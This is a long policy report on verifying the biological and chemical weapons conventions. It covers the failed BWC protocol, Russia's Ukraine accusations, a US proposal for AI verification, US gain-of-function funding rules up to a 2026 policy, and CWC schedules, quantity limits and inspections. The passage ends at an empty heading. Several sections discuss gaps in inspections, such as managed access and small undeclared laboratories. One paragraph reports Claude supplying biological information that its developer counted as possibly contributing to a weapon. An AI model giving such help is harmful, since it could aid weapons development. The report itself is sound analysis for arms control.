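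Other governments tried out a more regular system. Papers before the BWC Ad Hoc Group in July 1996 included a Canadian report on a practice visit to a defence research establishment, an Australian report on a trial inspection of a production plant and a joint report by Britain and Brazil. Such exercises can show how long a visit takes, which rooms inspectors need to see and how a host can protect unrelated secrets. They are a poor test of whether inspectors would catch a cheat, because the hosts had volunteered and had no weapons programme to hide. Canada also submitted a paper on the abuse of challenge inspections, which a state might request merely to look around a rival's laboratory.

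### The protocol and the American rejection

The Ad Hoc Group's failure to agree on what counted as a peaceful purpose or quantity was only part of its difficulty. It also had to decide which of the world's many biological facilities states should declare. If the net was too narrow, a state could put its weapons work somewhere undeclared. If it was too wide, the reports would bury anything suspicious under accounts of breweries and hospital laboratories. The negotiators' papers from July 1996 show a problem with nearly every option:

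| What a state might have to declare | Reason to include it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Biological defence programmes | Covers government-funded work at both military and civilian sites | No agreed definition; unclear whether military medicine counts |
| High-containment laboratories, built to keep dangerous organisms in | Covers sites that other rules might miss | Second-highest level too common, and standards differ between countries |
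| Work with listed agents | Concentrates on the organisms of most concern | "Work with" has no clear meaning; declaring every culture collection might be unworkable |
| Aerosol test chambers | Covers work on spreading agents through the air | Farming, environmental and public health work would need exemptions |
| Production plants | Covers sites with the scale and skill to make agents | Could bring in food processors and makers of detergent additives |
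| Genetic modification | Could make organisms easier to misuse | Routine in biotechnology; changes that make an organism more harmful are hard to define |

Combining criteria, for instance by asking only for sites that worked with listed agents and had production capacity, would have cut the number of irrelevant reports. But a state would also have known which combination to avoid, and the Soviet programme had been good at spreading its work over many sites. The negotiators also disagreed about how far back declarations of past programmes should go. Some wanted them to start from 1946, and others only from 1975 or the start of the protocol.

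By early 2001 the group had most of a text. It provided for declarations, visits to randomly chosen declared sites, and short-notice investigations of suspected breaches. Pearson wrote that the group would settle the remaining issues within months. On 25 July the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft even with changes.

The American government made two main arguments against inspection. The first was that it would not work, because a weapons programme needs little space and can use ordinary equipment. A cheating state could clean a laboratory before a visit or work at an undeclared site, and other states might gain false confidence when inspectors found nothing. The second was that inspection would do harm, because inspectors could learn which threats the United States could not counter when they visited defence laboratories,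 and could pick up trade secrets when they visited drug companies.

Supporters of the protocol, among them many of America's European allies, thought that inspectors, even if they could not read a scientist's intentions, could compare a declaration with a building, its records and its staff's answers, and then ask about anything that did not fit. A cheating state would have to keep a false story consistent across all of these for years. Critics of Washington added that the government was complaining of weak provisions on visits that its own negotiators had helped to weaken.

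Iraq gives some support to both sides. Inspectors there did tell offensive from defensive work, largely by the kind of comparison the protocol's supporters had in mind. But they had unlimited access and the pressure of sanctions behind them, and the work still took four years. The protocol would have given inspectors a small fraction of that access. It would probably have made a programme as large as Biopreparat's harder and riskier to hide, because large fermenters and thousands of staff leave traces. It would have done much less against a few scientists in a single undeclared laboratory. The United States judged the protocol mainly by whether it could verify compliance, and by that standard the rejection was reasonable. The parties could also have considered whether a partial deterrent was worth the burden on honest laboratories, but the American decision ended the negotiations before they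 could answer that question together.

At the review conference that December, the United States asked the parties to end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and they suspended the meeting for a year. When they resumed, they agreed only to hold annual discussions, without negotiations.

### Russia's complaint about Ukraine

In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. It used both of the convention's procedures for suspected violations: a consultative meeting of the parties and a complaint to the UN Security Council.

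The United States had supported 46 Ukrainian laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites through a Pentagon programme that began as an effort to secure dangerous materials left over from the Soviet Union. The money went towards safer storage of disease samples and better detection of outbreaks. Russia pointed to the Pentagon's involvement, the presence of dangerous organisms and the destruction of samples at the start of the invasion.

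All of these facts have a peaceful explanation. A laboratory that diagnoses anthrax in cattle has to keep anthrax, and destroying samples is a sensible precaution when an army is approaching. The World Health Organization had advised Ukraine to destroy its high-threat samples. The Soviet programme also had military funding and dangerous organisms, but the evidence that settled the Iraqi case was missing in Ukraine. Russia did not show unexplained volumes of agent, production lines or filled munitions, and no credible insider described a weapons project.

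The consultative meeting, in August and September 2022, ended without agreement on the accusations. According to a State Department account in HSToday's *U.S. Refutes Russia’s Claims of Biological Weapons Development in Ukraine*, the Russian delegation circulated a draft statement with its conclusions before the United States and Ukraine began their presentations. Russia then asked the Security Council to set up a commission to investigate the accusations. On 2 November, only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

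The defeat ended the formal complaint but could not clear the laboratories as an independent inspection might have. A state risks little by making a false accusation when no trusted body can examine it. The subject has stayed on the agenda. In August 2026 Russia was still pressing for annual reports to cover military laboratories abroad, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from the talks in Geneva.

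### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal was a surprise because the United States had resisted talks on verification since 2001. Russia called the idea "brilliant". In October the United States (2025) told a General Assembly committee that it wanted to develop modern tools, above all AI, for "enforcement, verification and implementation".

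The United States gave few details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on a specialist disarmament blog, describes a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025 at which Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, explained the initiative. He said that AI might possibly support verification one day, but he specifically suggested only that it could help states fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. When he returned to verification at the end, he did not connect it with AI. The United States submitted no working paper and does not appear to have published a detailed plan since.

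AI could help analyse large amounts of text and data, for example by comparing a country's declarations with its scientific papers and trade records. An order like Iraq's 39 tonnes of growth medium would stand out. Georgetown Security Studies Review argues that any credible system would have to build on the convention's existing procedures and what the parties agree to. Software cannot analyse records that a state refuses to hand over, and UNSCOM got its figures because suppliers' governments cooperated and the Security Council had authorised the search.

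Faster analysis would not settle the question of purpose either. Fluegel notes in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025) that some specialists now doubt whether true verification is possible, because biotechnology is dual use. He thought Trump's speech mattered more as a sign of American interest than as a technical plan.

AI companies have had the same difficulty with their own users. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to judge whether biological requests were hostile. The company considered technical signs, such as whether the organism could cause a pandemic, and the user's country, institution and attempts to hide their identity. In one case Claude supplied information because the research was explicitly about weakening an organism, though Anthropic counted the activity among those that could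 contribute to a weapon.

### The talks in Geneva

The convention's 189 parties have been negotiating again. Their 2022 review conference created a working group to strengthen the convention, with compliance and verification among its seven subjects. The group decides by consensus, so any one government can block its report. It was due to finish in December 2025, but CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) recorded that the session ended without a final report. The parties' annual meeting followed and lasted a single day because Russia blocked its agenda.

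The draft report would not create inspectors. The December 2025 version, as described by The Trench, would set up another working group, open to all parties, to develop measures for checking compliance, possibly including legally binding ones. It would also create two bodies with more immediate tasks, one to review scientific advances and the other to organise technical help for poorer countries. Many of those countries want easier access to biotechnology in return for tighter rules, while exporters want to keep their right to refuse a sale. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists controls on transfers among the most contested issues.

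In August 2026 the group met for its ninth session. Iran and Russia had been the main objectors at recent sessions, but on the first day the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the section on verification. Delegates also refused to confirm passages they had accepted in informal talks, to the chairman's evident annoyance. By the end of the week they had settled almost the whole list of topics that future verification talks might cover, partly by borrowing language from Article I.

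CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reported that 93.5 per cent of the text had been agreed formally or informally. That figure overstates the negotiations' progress, because every passage remains provisional until the parties accept the whole report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process might implode without an agreement. Some delegates were already wondering privately whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thought the Geneva Protocol of 1925 was an obvious choice, partly because it has no provisions on technical cooperation to argue about.

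The tenth and last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, giving delegates five days to finish. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged them to agree that week so that the 2027 review conference could adopt their recommendations. The chairman had told them in August that they might need to word some decisions to take effect at that conference, or the parties could have to wait for the following one, in 2032.

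## Rules that restrict biological research itself

The Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to enforce the ban at home but lets it choose which laws to use. A state that wants to limit research itself has to write its own rules, and the United States has been trying to do so since 2012. Under Article I of the convention, whether work is banned depends on its purpose. Reviewers applying the American rules mostly set purpose aside and look at the type of experiment and its likely result, because a virus that escapes from a vaccine laboratory can spread as far as one from a weapons laboratory.

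*Gain-of-function research* gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Such research is common in biology and often harmless. The disputes are about experiments that could make a pathogen (an organism that causes disease) spread more easily or do more damage. *Dual-use research of concern* is an overlapping category of work whose results someone could misuse to cause serious harm.

### The bird flu papers and the 2014 pause

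In 2011 two teams supported by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets, which have airways similar to ours. H5N1 rarely spread from person to person, but it killed an estimated 60 per cent of the people who caught it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

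By then the experiments were over, and the government could only argue about publication. Its advisory board on biosecurity first asked the journals to leave out some details, then accepted revised versions in March 2012. Both papers appeared that year. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, flu researchers voluntarily stopped similar work until January 2013.

The government's first policy on dual-use research, also from March 2012, moved the review to an earlier stage. Federal agencies had to check the projects they funded or were considering funding, and identify any that used one of 15 listed agents and toxins and could reasonably be expected to produce one of seven effects, such as making an agent easier to spread. They then had to reduce the risk, for instance by changing the experiment. The list of agents made screening quick, since a laboratory knows which organisms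 it holds, but it did not include the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS.

In October 2014, after several safety lapses in government laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments that officials reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* did not cover tests of naturally occurring viruses unless scientists expected the tests to have the same effect. The head of a funding agency could also exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security.

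NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, later said that the pause had affected 21 projects and that 10 of them had received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. That left 11 projects paused. The exceptions might mean that the pause was first applied too broadly or that officials were lenient afterwards, but the totals alone are not enough to tell which.

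One project that NIH never paused has caused more argument than the 21 it did. Researchers altered bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology with NIH money that came through an American organisation, EcoHealth Alliance. Critics said the pause should have covered this work. Defenders answered that the researchers had not enhanced the original virus because it could already infect human cells, and NIH reportedly agreed. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an account by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes an informal committee of NIH scientists that discussed doubts about the work in 2016 but relied on assumptions and did not check further.

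### Few reviews, then a wider policy

NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), published a permanent review framework. A panel of experts would examine certain proposals before HHS decided whether to fund them. BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) explains that the framework covered enhanced versions of pathogens that were likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. By early 2023 HHS had reviewed only three projects under it, and no other department had set up its own review.

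Three reviews in five years could mean that such research is rare, or that NIH staff, who had to refer proposals to the panel, seldom recognised it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, advised HHS in 2023 to adopt standard terms so that staff would identify these proposals consistently. HHS had not done so by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

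A new policy in May 2024 replaced the short list of agents with broader categories and added threats to crops and livestock. Universities and funding agencies would jointly review most covered research, and the department would also review experiments that might create a pandemic pathogen. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's rules as too weak, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that he would give the new policy an A minus, though he regretted that the public would not learn the details of risky projects.

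The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that directed officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. NIH gave grant-holders 13 days to report any of their work that met the new definition. Staff at its infectious disease institute listed projects that might qualify, then removed those they thought did not. NIH's leadership called the removals inappropriate and had staff submit the full list, according to the statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. In July 2025 NIH suspended 40 projects.

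The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It came more than ten months late and, for the first time, bans federal funding for a whole class of experiments.

| Rule | Organisms covered | Result that brings a project under the rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy | 15 listed agents and toxins | One of seven effects, with results that someone could misuse | Review and measures to reduce risk |
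| 2014 pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | More transmissible or more harmful virus | No new funding, with exceptions |
| 2017 framework | Pathogens likely to cause a pandemic | Enhanced version of such a pathogen | Expert review before funding |
| 2024 policy | Wider categories of pathogens and toxins | Listed effects, or a pathogen with greater pandemic potential | Review by the institution and agency, and by the department for the riskiest work |
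| 2026 policy | Any harmful biological agent | One of seven effects, with serious consequences for society | Ban on federal funding |

The ban is not yet fully in operation. Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to tell universities how to apply it, although another passage of the policy allows them 180 days. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still listed NIH's guidance as pending and the flagged projects as paused.

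### How a proposal is classified

The first judgement belongs to the scientist who wants the money. Under the 2026 policy, a proposal goes through these steps:

1. Before applying, the lead researcher decides whether the work is, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function research, and confirms the answer in writing.
2. If it might be, the researcher and a committee at the university, with at least five qualified members, write a first analysis of risks and benefits.
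3. The funding agency checks the researcher's answer. If it is considering the proposal, the researcher and the committee prepare a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming the forbidden kind.
4. A single review body for the whole government makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. The government describes this body as independent, although the funding agencies set it up and officials sit on it alongside other experts.
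5. The agency decides whether to fund the project.

The review body can also audit up to a quarter of the proposals whose authors answered no at the first step.

All of them have to compare the proposal with seven outcomes:

- making an agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules
- disrupting a useful immune response or the effect of a vaccine
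- making the agent resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

These seven effects are nearly the same as those in the 2012 policy. Under that policy, research involving them was reviewed if the organism was on a short list. Such research can now be banned, whatever the organism.

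The government will not fund research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed outcome if the work is also capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that hospitals cannot handle. "Seeks" brings back a narrow kind of purpose test, under which a scientist who deliberately makes a virus more transmissible is seeking a listed outcome even if the goal is to design a vaccine. "Achieves" means that a lawful project can become a forbidden one after it has started.

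The hardest judgement is predicting what an experiment will produce. Work that carries a "substantial risk" of a dangerous outcome is banned. If experts would expect such an outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", the work is "potential" gain-of-function research, which the government may fund after review. Outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely do not count. The policy does not define these levels of risk as percentages. If three reviewers put the chance of a dangerous result at 2, 15 and 40 per cent, they could place the same experiment in three different classes even if they agreed on what the terms mean. Under a footnote in the policy, reviewers should also weigh any contribution to vaccines and treatments against the possible harm, so a project's benefits can affect whether it counts as dangerous.

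The policy also distinguishes between designing an organism and making one. A scientist may use software to design a new biological agent, unless the work involves a foreign country or institution of concern, but the rules apply once a proposal includes plans to create the agent. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House will have a group of agencies monitor such design work instead of prohibiting it. The split between banned work and work allowed under review resembles the one between "banned" and "controlled" research in the draft agreement on AI.

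### Where prediction fails

Scientists do research partly because they cannot predict the result. In 2001 Australian researchers who were looking for a way to control mouse plagues reported that their altered mousepox virus could overcome vaccination. That is the second outcome on the list, and the researchers had not been trying to produce it. A reviewer who read their proposal would have had little reason to stop the work.

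The 2026 policy requires scientists who get an unexpected result to stop at once and report it within 24 hours. This can prevent further experiments, but by then the altered organism already exists and the people in the laboratory know how they made it. Scientists also have a reason not to report, because they may lose the project, although they may lose federal funding for up to five years if they fail to "recognize and report" the result.

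Rules can also err the other way, by stopping harmless work. About half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site. Tuberculosis is serious, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Some of the other suspended projects were antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen. Reason (2025) reported that even opponents of gain-of-function research criticised the selection. This can happen when the rules cover every organism. For example, studying how a bacterium becomes resistant to a drug comes close to the third outcome on the list, even if the bacterium could never start a pandemic.

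Whether the 2026 policy avoids this depends on how strictly reviewers apply the condition about serious consequences for society. Lipsitch thought the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall, quoted by 虎嗅网, thought it was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

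### The case for and against restriction

Scientists who oppose the restrictions argue that viruses mutate anyway, and that it is better to learn which mutations are dangerous before they appear in nature. Health authorities could then watch for them and prepare vaccines. The American Society for Microbiology said that shutting down the categories of research in the 2026 policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead.

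Supporters of restriction doubt the benefits of this research. A mutation found in the laboratory may never occur in nature, and developers usually design vaccines against threats that already exist. Some also argue that safer methods, such as computer modelling or work on vaccines that protect against many strains, could bring much the same benefits. Above all, an accident could harm people all over the world who never agreed to the risk.

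Of eight specialists GAO interviewed, seven said the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but only four thought it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. Seven agreed that it carried safety and security risks. GAO's literature review found no outbreak that had definitely come from such research. One specialist was convinced that COVID-19 had come from it, while another thought a laboratory accident was possible but considered other explanations plausible too.

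Better figures on accidents would help in judging whether research is worth the risk, but no single body collects them, and without reliable data any estimate of the risk is a guess. If a laboratory's work has a one in 10,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that kills a million people, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year, which few vaccine studies could justify. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is one death a year, and the work might well be worth doing.

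The potential scale of an accident is still a good reason to restrict experiments before one happens. But that argument applies to pathogens that could spread out of control, which are a small part of what the 2026 definition might cover, so it gives little support for stopping tuberculosis research.

### What funding conditions can reach

Nearly all of these rules are conditions on federal money. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that no general federal law with enforceable penalties governs laboratory safety and security. The government can change funding conditions quickly and without a vote in Congress, and losing every federal grant is a serious threat to a university. A company that takes no federal money has much less reason to comply. By one estimate, the private sector accounts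 for a quarter of US research on human pathogens.

The 2026 policy extends slightly beyond federal grants. A university that receives federal money for biology must also check its privately funded projects and report each year any that fall under the definitions. But the ban covers only federal funding, so the university could apparently report a dangerous experiment and continue it with private money. The government only encourages institutions with no federal funding to adopt similar checks, and warns that those that don't may find it harder to get grants and contracts later. It acknowledges that stopping all such research would require legislation. Bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 would create an independent board to approve risky projects, but only those seeking federal funds.

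The closest thing to a general law is the Federal Select Agent Program. Anyone who holds one of its listed agents or toxins must register, regardless of who funds the work, and the government can fine violators. In 2023 the register covered 226 organisations and 8,599 people. But the programme mainly controls who may possess, use and transfer dangerous organisms. It can cover a new laboratory-made organism once officials add it to the list, as they did in 2021 with certain hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses. A funding agency, by contrast, can refuse to pay for an experiment before anyone has made the organism.

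Funding conditions have an advantage over national law because they can apply to research abroad. One of the two bird flu teams worked in the Netherlands, and the United States had a say in its research because NIH was paying for it. The 2026 policy gives up some of that influence by ending federal support for biological research in countries of concern and allowing other foreign projects only where the funding agency finds the laboratory's oversight adequate. This keeps American money out of badly run laboratories, but a foreign team that finds another sponsor no longer has to tell the US government about its work. The Wuhan dispute suggests that the lost influence may have been modest, since NIH was paying for that work and still had trouble deciding whether its own rules applied.

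## How the Chemical Weapons Convention adds lists, quantities and inspections

Like the biological ban, the Chemical Weapons Convention has a general purpose criterion, which makes any poison illegal if its owner means to use it as a weapon. It also has lists of substances, limits in grams and tonnes, and an organisation with its own inspectors, none of which the biological negotiators could agree on. The lists and limits set out which chemicals the convention's 193 parties must report, and how much of the most dangerous ones a laboratory may make before inspectors visit.

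### The purpose test

Article II of the Convention treats any toxic chemical, or any precursor used to make one, as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. A chemical counts as toxic if it can kill, temporarily disable or permanently harm people or animals, whatever its origin and whether or not it appears on the Convention's lists. Chlorine is therefore lawful at a waterworks but becomes a chemical weapon when a helicopter drops a cylinder of it on a village.

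The biological convention requires a "justification", while the chemical convention bases its test directly on intention and then uses types and quantities as a check. *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from NACWC, India's national authority for the chemical convention, explains that this check guards against abuse of the intention test.

There are four groups of permitted purposes:

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical and other peaceful purposes
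- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, if the work is "directly related" to it
- military purposes that do not rely on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare, such as rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The convention lists research as a permitted purpose in its own right, although the words "other peaceful purposes" at the end of the same item suggest that the research must be peaceful. A chemist may therefore make a new nerve agent to test an antidote, but not to arm soldiers. The convention does not define "develop", so it is less clear whether a design that exists only on paper or in a computer would break it.

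### What the lists are for

The lists, called schedules, determine what states must declare and what inspectors visit, not what is illegal. An unlisted chemical is still banned as a weapon, and a company may lawfully make most of the listed ones for permitted purposes.

The schedules rank chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much peaceful industry needs them. Guidance from the UK government (2016) describes Schedule 1 as chemicals with a history as weapons and little or no other use. Schedule 2 chemicals have limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3 chemicals are common in industry. A further category covers large plants that make ordinary organic chemicals, because they might be able to switch to making more dangerous ones.

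| Category | Peaceful use | Output that makes a site open to routine inspection | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Little or none | Any declared production site | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Limited | More than 10 kg to 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Widespread | More than 200 tonnes a year | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | Ordinary industry | More than 200 tonnes a year | 130 |

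In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Fernando Arias reported that inspectors made 200 visits to industrial sites in 39 countries. Nearly two-thirds of the visits were to plants that made no listed chemical in significant quantities, which is sensible if the concern is what a factory could produce. But states have declared more than 4,000 such plants, so at 130 visits a year the average plant would be inspected about once in 30 years.

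### The limits on Schedule 1 chemicals

Schedule 1 includes nerve agents, mustard gas and two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. A state may have them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Law enforcement is missing from this shorter list, so no police force may use a Schedule 1 chemical. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the limits in full:

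- **One tonne per state.** A state may never hold more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals together for these purposes, and may not acquire more than one tonne in any year.
- **One main site.** Production normally takes place at a *single small-scale facility*, which the government approves. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and all the vessels above five litres may hold no more than 500 litres between them.
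- **One extra site for protection.** A state may approve one other facility that makes up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes.
- **Other research and medical sites.** A state may approve any number of facilities that each make between 100 g and 10 kg a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes.
- **Small laboratories.** A laboratory that makes less than 100 g a year for those same purposes has no duty to declare its work or accept routine inspections.

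One tonne of nerve agent could kill a great many people, but it is very little for a war. States that joined the convention declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. The one-tonne cap stops a state from supplying an army under cover of research, while leaving room for almost any real research programme.

The limits on vessels are useful because an inspector can check them by measuring, without having to judge what the staff intend. The annex also forbids production lines set up to run continuously at the small-scale facility, so even a state that ignored the annual cap could build up a stock there only slowly.

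The exemption for small laboratories does not cover protective work. A university can make 50 g to study a disease without telling the OPCW, but a defence laboratory making the same amount to test gas masks must do so at a declared site. The difference makes sense because defensive military research is hard to tell from offensive research. University chemists also rarely need more than a few grams, and requiring them to declare every batch would have produced many reports with little useful information.

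### Three laboratories

Suppose a state has three laboratories that make Schedule 1 chemicals. The first makes 50 g a year for medical research, the second makes 5 kg a year to develop a drug, and the third makes 50 kg a year to test protective suits and filters.

| Laboratory | Government approval | Declarations | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 g, medical research | Not required by the convention | None | None |
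| 5 kg, drug development | Required | Before opening, then every year | Yes |
| 50 kg, protective testing | Required, and only as the state's single small-scale facility | Before opening, then every year, in more detail | Yes |

The second and third laboratories must send the OPCW a technical description at least 180 days before they start work. After that, each files two reports a year, one on what it made and one on what it expects to make. The third must also supply detailed diagrams and an inventory of its equipment. According to the American Chemical Society, inspectors visit a single small-scale facility twice a year on average.

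At the small-scale facility, inspectors mainly check that the declared amounts are right and that the total stays under a tonne. At the drug laboratory, they also check that the quantity is "consistent with needs for the declared purpose", which requires some judgement about the research. If the project could succeed with 200 g, they would have reason to ask about the remaining 4.8 kg.

If the first laboratory switched to testing gas masks, this change of purpose would end its exemption, and it would have to become the state's one extra protective site or move its work to the small-scale facility. If a fourth laboratory also wanted to make 50 kg, the state would have to refuse, even though the combined output would be only about a tenth of a tonne.

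The three together make 55.05 kg. The first laboratory's 50 g counts towards the state's one-tonne limit, but the OPCW has no routine way to learn of it. Twenty such laboratories could make a kilogram a year without any declaration. That would be lawful if the research was genuine and a violation if it was a cover, but the quantity rules provide no way to distinguish the two cases.

### A routine inspection

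Most inspections check whether a state's declarations are true. At a plant that makes a Schedule 2 chemical, a visit goes roughly as follows:

1. The OPCW gives the government at least 48 hours' notice. For Schedule 3 and other plants it gives 120 hours.
2. The managers brief the inspectors on the site's layout, work and safety rules, for no more than three hours.
3. The inspectors tour the plant. They compare the equipment with the declaration, go through production and shipping records, and question the staff.
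4. They may ask for a sample, which the plant's own staff usually take while the inspectors watch.
5. The inspectors give the host their preliminary findings within 24 hours of finishing, and a final report follows within 30 days, with any comments from the host.

A visit to a Schedule 2 plant can last up to four days, and a visit to a Schedule 3 or other plant normally lasts one. Inspectors check whether the plant has made any Schedule 1 chemical and whether material has gone missing. They rarely take samples. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) counted six missions with sampling and analysis that year. So on most visits, inspectors rely on observation, documents and what the staff tell them.

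Inspections cover research only marginally. The treaty's definition of a plant site, in the copy published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), includes research and development laboratories along with offices, warehouses and the medical centre. But inspectors concentrate on the declared production plant. They can ask to see other parts of the site to clear up an ambiguity, and at many sites the host has some say in how much access they get.

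The OPCW planned 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. In March 2026 Arias warned that it might not be able to meet the 2026 target because of rising travel costs, a worsening security situation and restrictions in several countries.

### Destroying the declared stocks

Inspectors also supervised the destruction of existing weapons. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for a student simulation of the organisation, puts the declared total at 72,304 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of these weapons in July 2023. According to India's NACWC, inspectors made 2,053 visits to 46 destruction sites. Fourteen states had declared 97 production facilities. They destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use.

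This is the convention's greatest success, and no other treaty has eliminated so large a declared arsenal under international supervision. The total excludes anything that a state chose not to declare. It also excludes weapons that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War, which the two countries are still digging up. By the end of January 2026, Japan had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items.

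### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

The convention provides for challenge inspections to address undeclared activity. *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, calls them the convention's most significant provision. The accused state has no right to refuse one. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

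The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' warning before the inspection team arrives. It can argue about the boundary of the area to inspect, and the team may wait up to 108 hours before it gets inside. Meanwhile, inspectors can watch the exits. Once they are in, the state may cover equipment, switch off computers and limit inspectors to randomly chosen rooms, a practice called *managed access*. This protects legitimate secrets but could also help to hide a small amount of illegal work, though a factory would be much harder to hide.

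No state has ever used the procedure, although the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the convention's first five years, which Iran denied. Governments seldom explain why they didn't request an inspection, so the reasons are partly guesswork, but several are plausible. A state that asks for an inspection has to name a place, which may reveal how it gets its intelligence. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to be innocent, and its accuser looks careless or malicious. The accused state may also request an inspection in return. And the first request will seem more hostile the longer the procedure goes unused.

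States also have milder options under Article IX, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. A party can ask the Executive Council to clarify a suspicious situation. If that does not settle the doubt within 60 days, the party can request a special session of all the parties.

Sudan shows how slowly this can go. The United States has accused the Sudanese army of using chemical weapons in the country's civil war. In July 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania, with support from Guinea-Bissau, asked Sudan for clarification through the Council. Sudan replied, but Canada's *National Statement* to a later Council meeting called its answers unsatisfactory. In March 2026 Arias said that the OPCW had received no sufficiently substantiated request to do more, and that his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative.

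Sudan set up a national committee to investigate. In July 2026 its foreign ministry rejected American remarks that the committee could not replace an OPCW investigation, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Rejects U.S. Remarks On Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int’l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026) reported that the government said it had never intended the committee as a replacement and was ready to work with the OPCW to check the accusations. In November the parties approved a new group of African members for the Executive Council, and allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026) reported that Sudan had lost its place. The allegations were still unresolved sixteen months after the first questions.

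*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing sites that they linked to Syria's weapons programme. The bombing came a week after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma. An inspection would have been the lawful course and would have tested the procedure, but it might not have found much. OPCW teams had visited one of the bombed sites, a research centre at Barzeh, in 2017 and had seen nothing that broke the rules. Another clean result would have been awkward for the United States and its allies, which probably helps to explain why they did not request an inspection.

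### Nerve agents outside the lists

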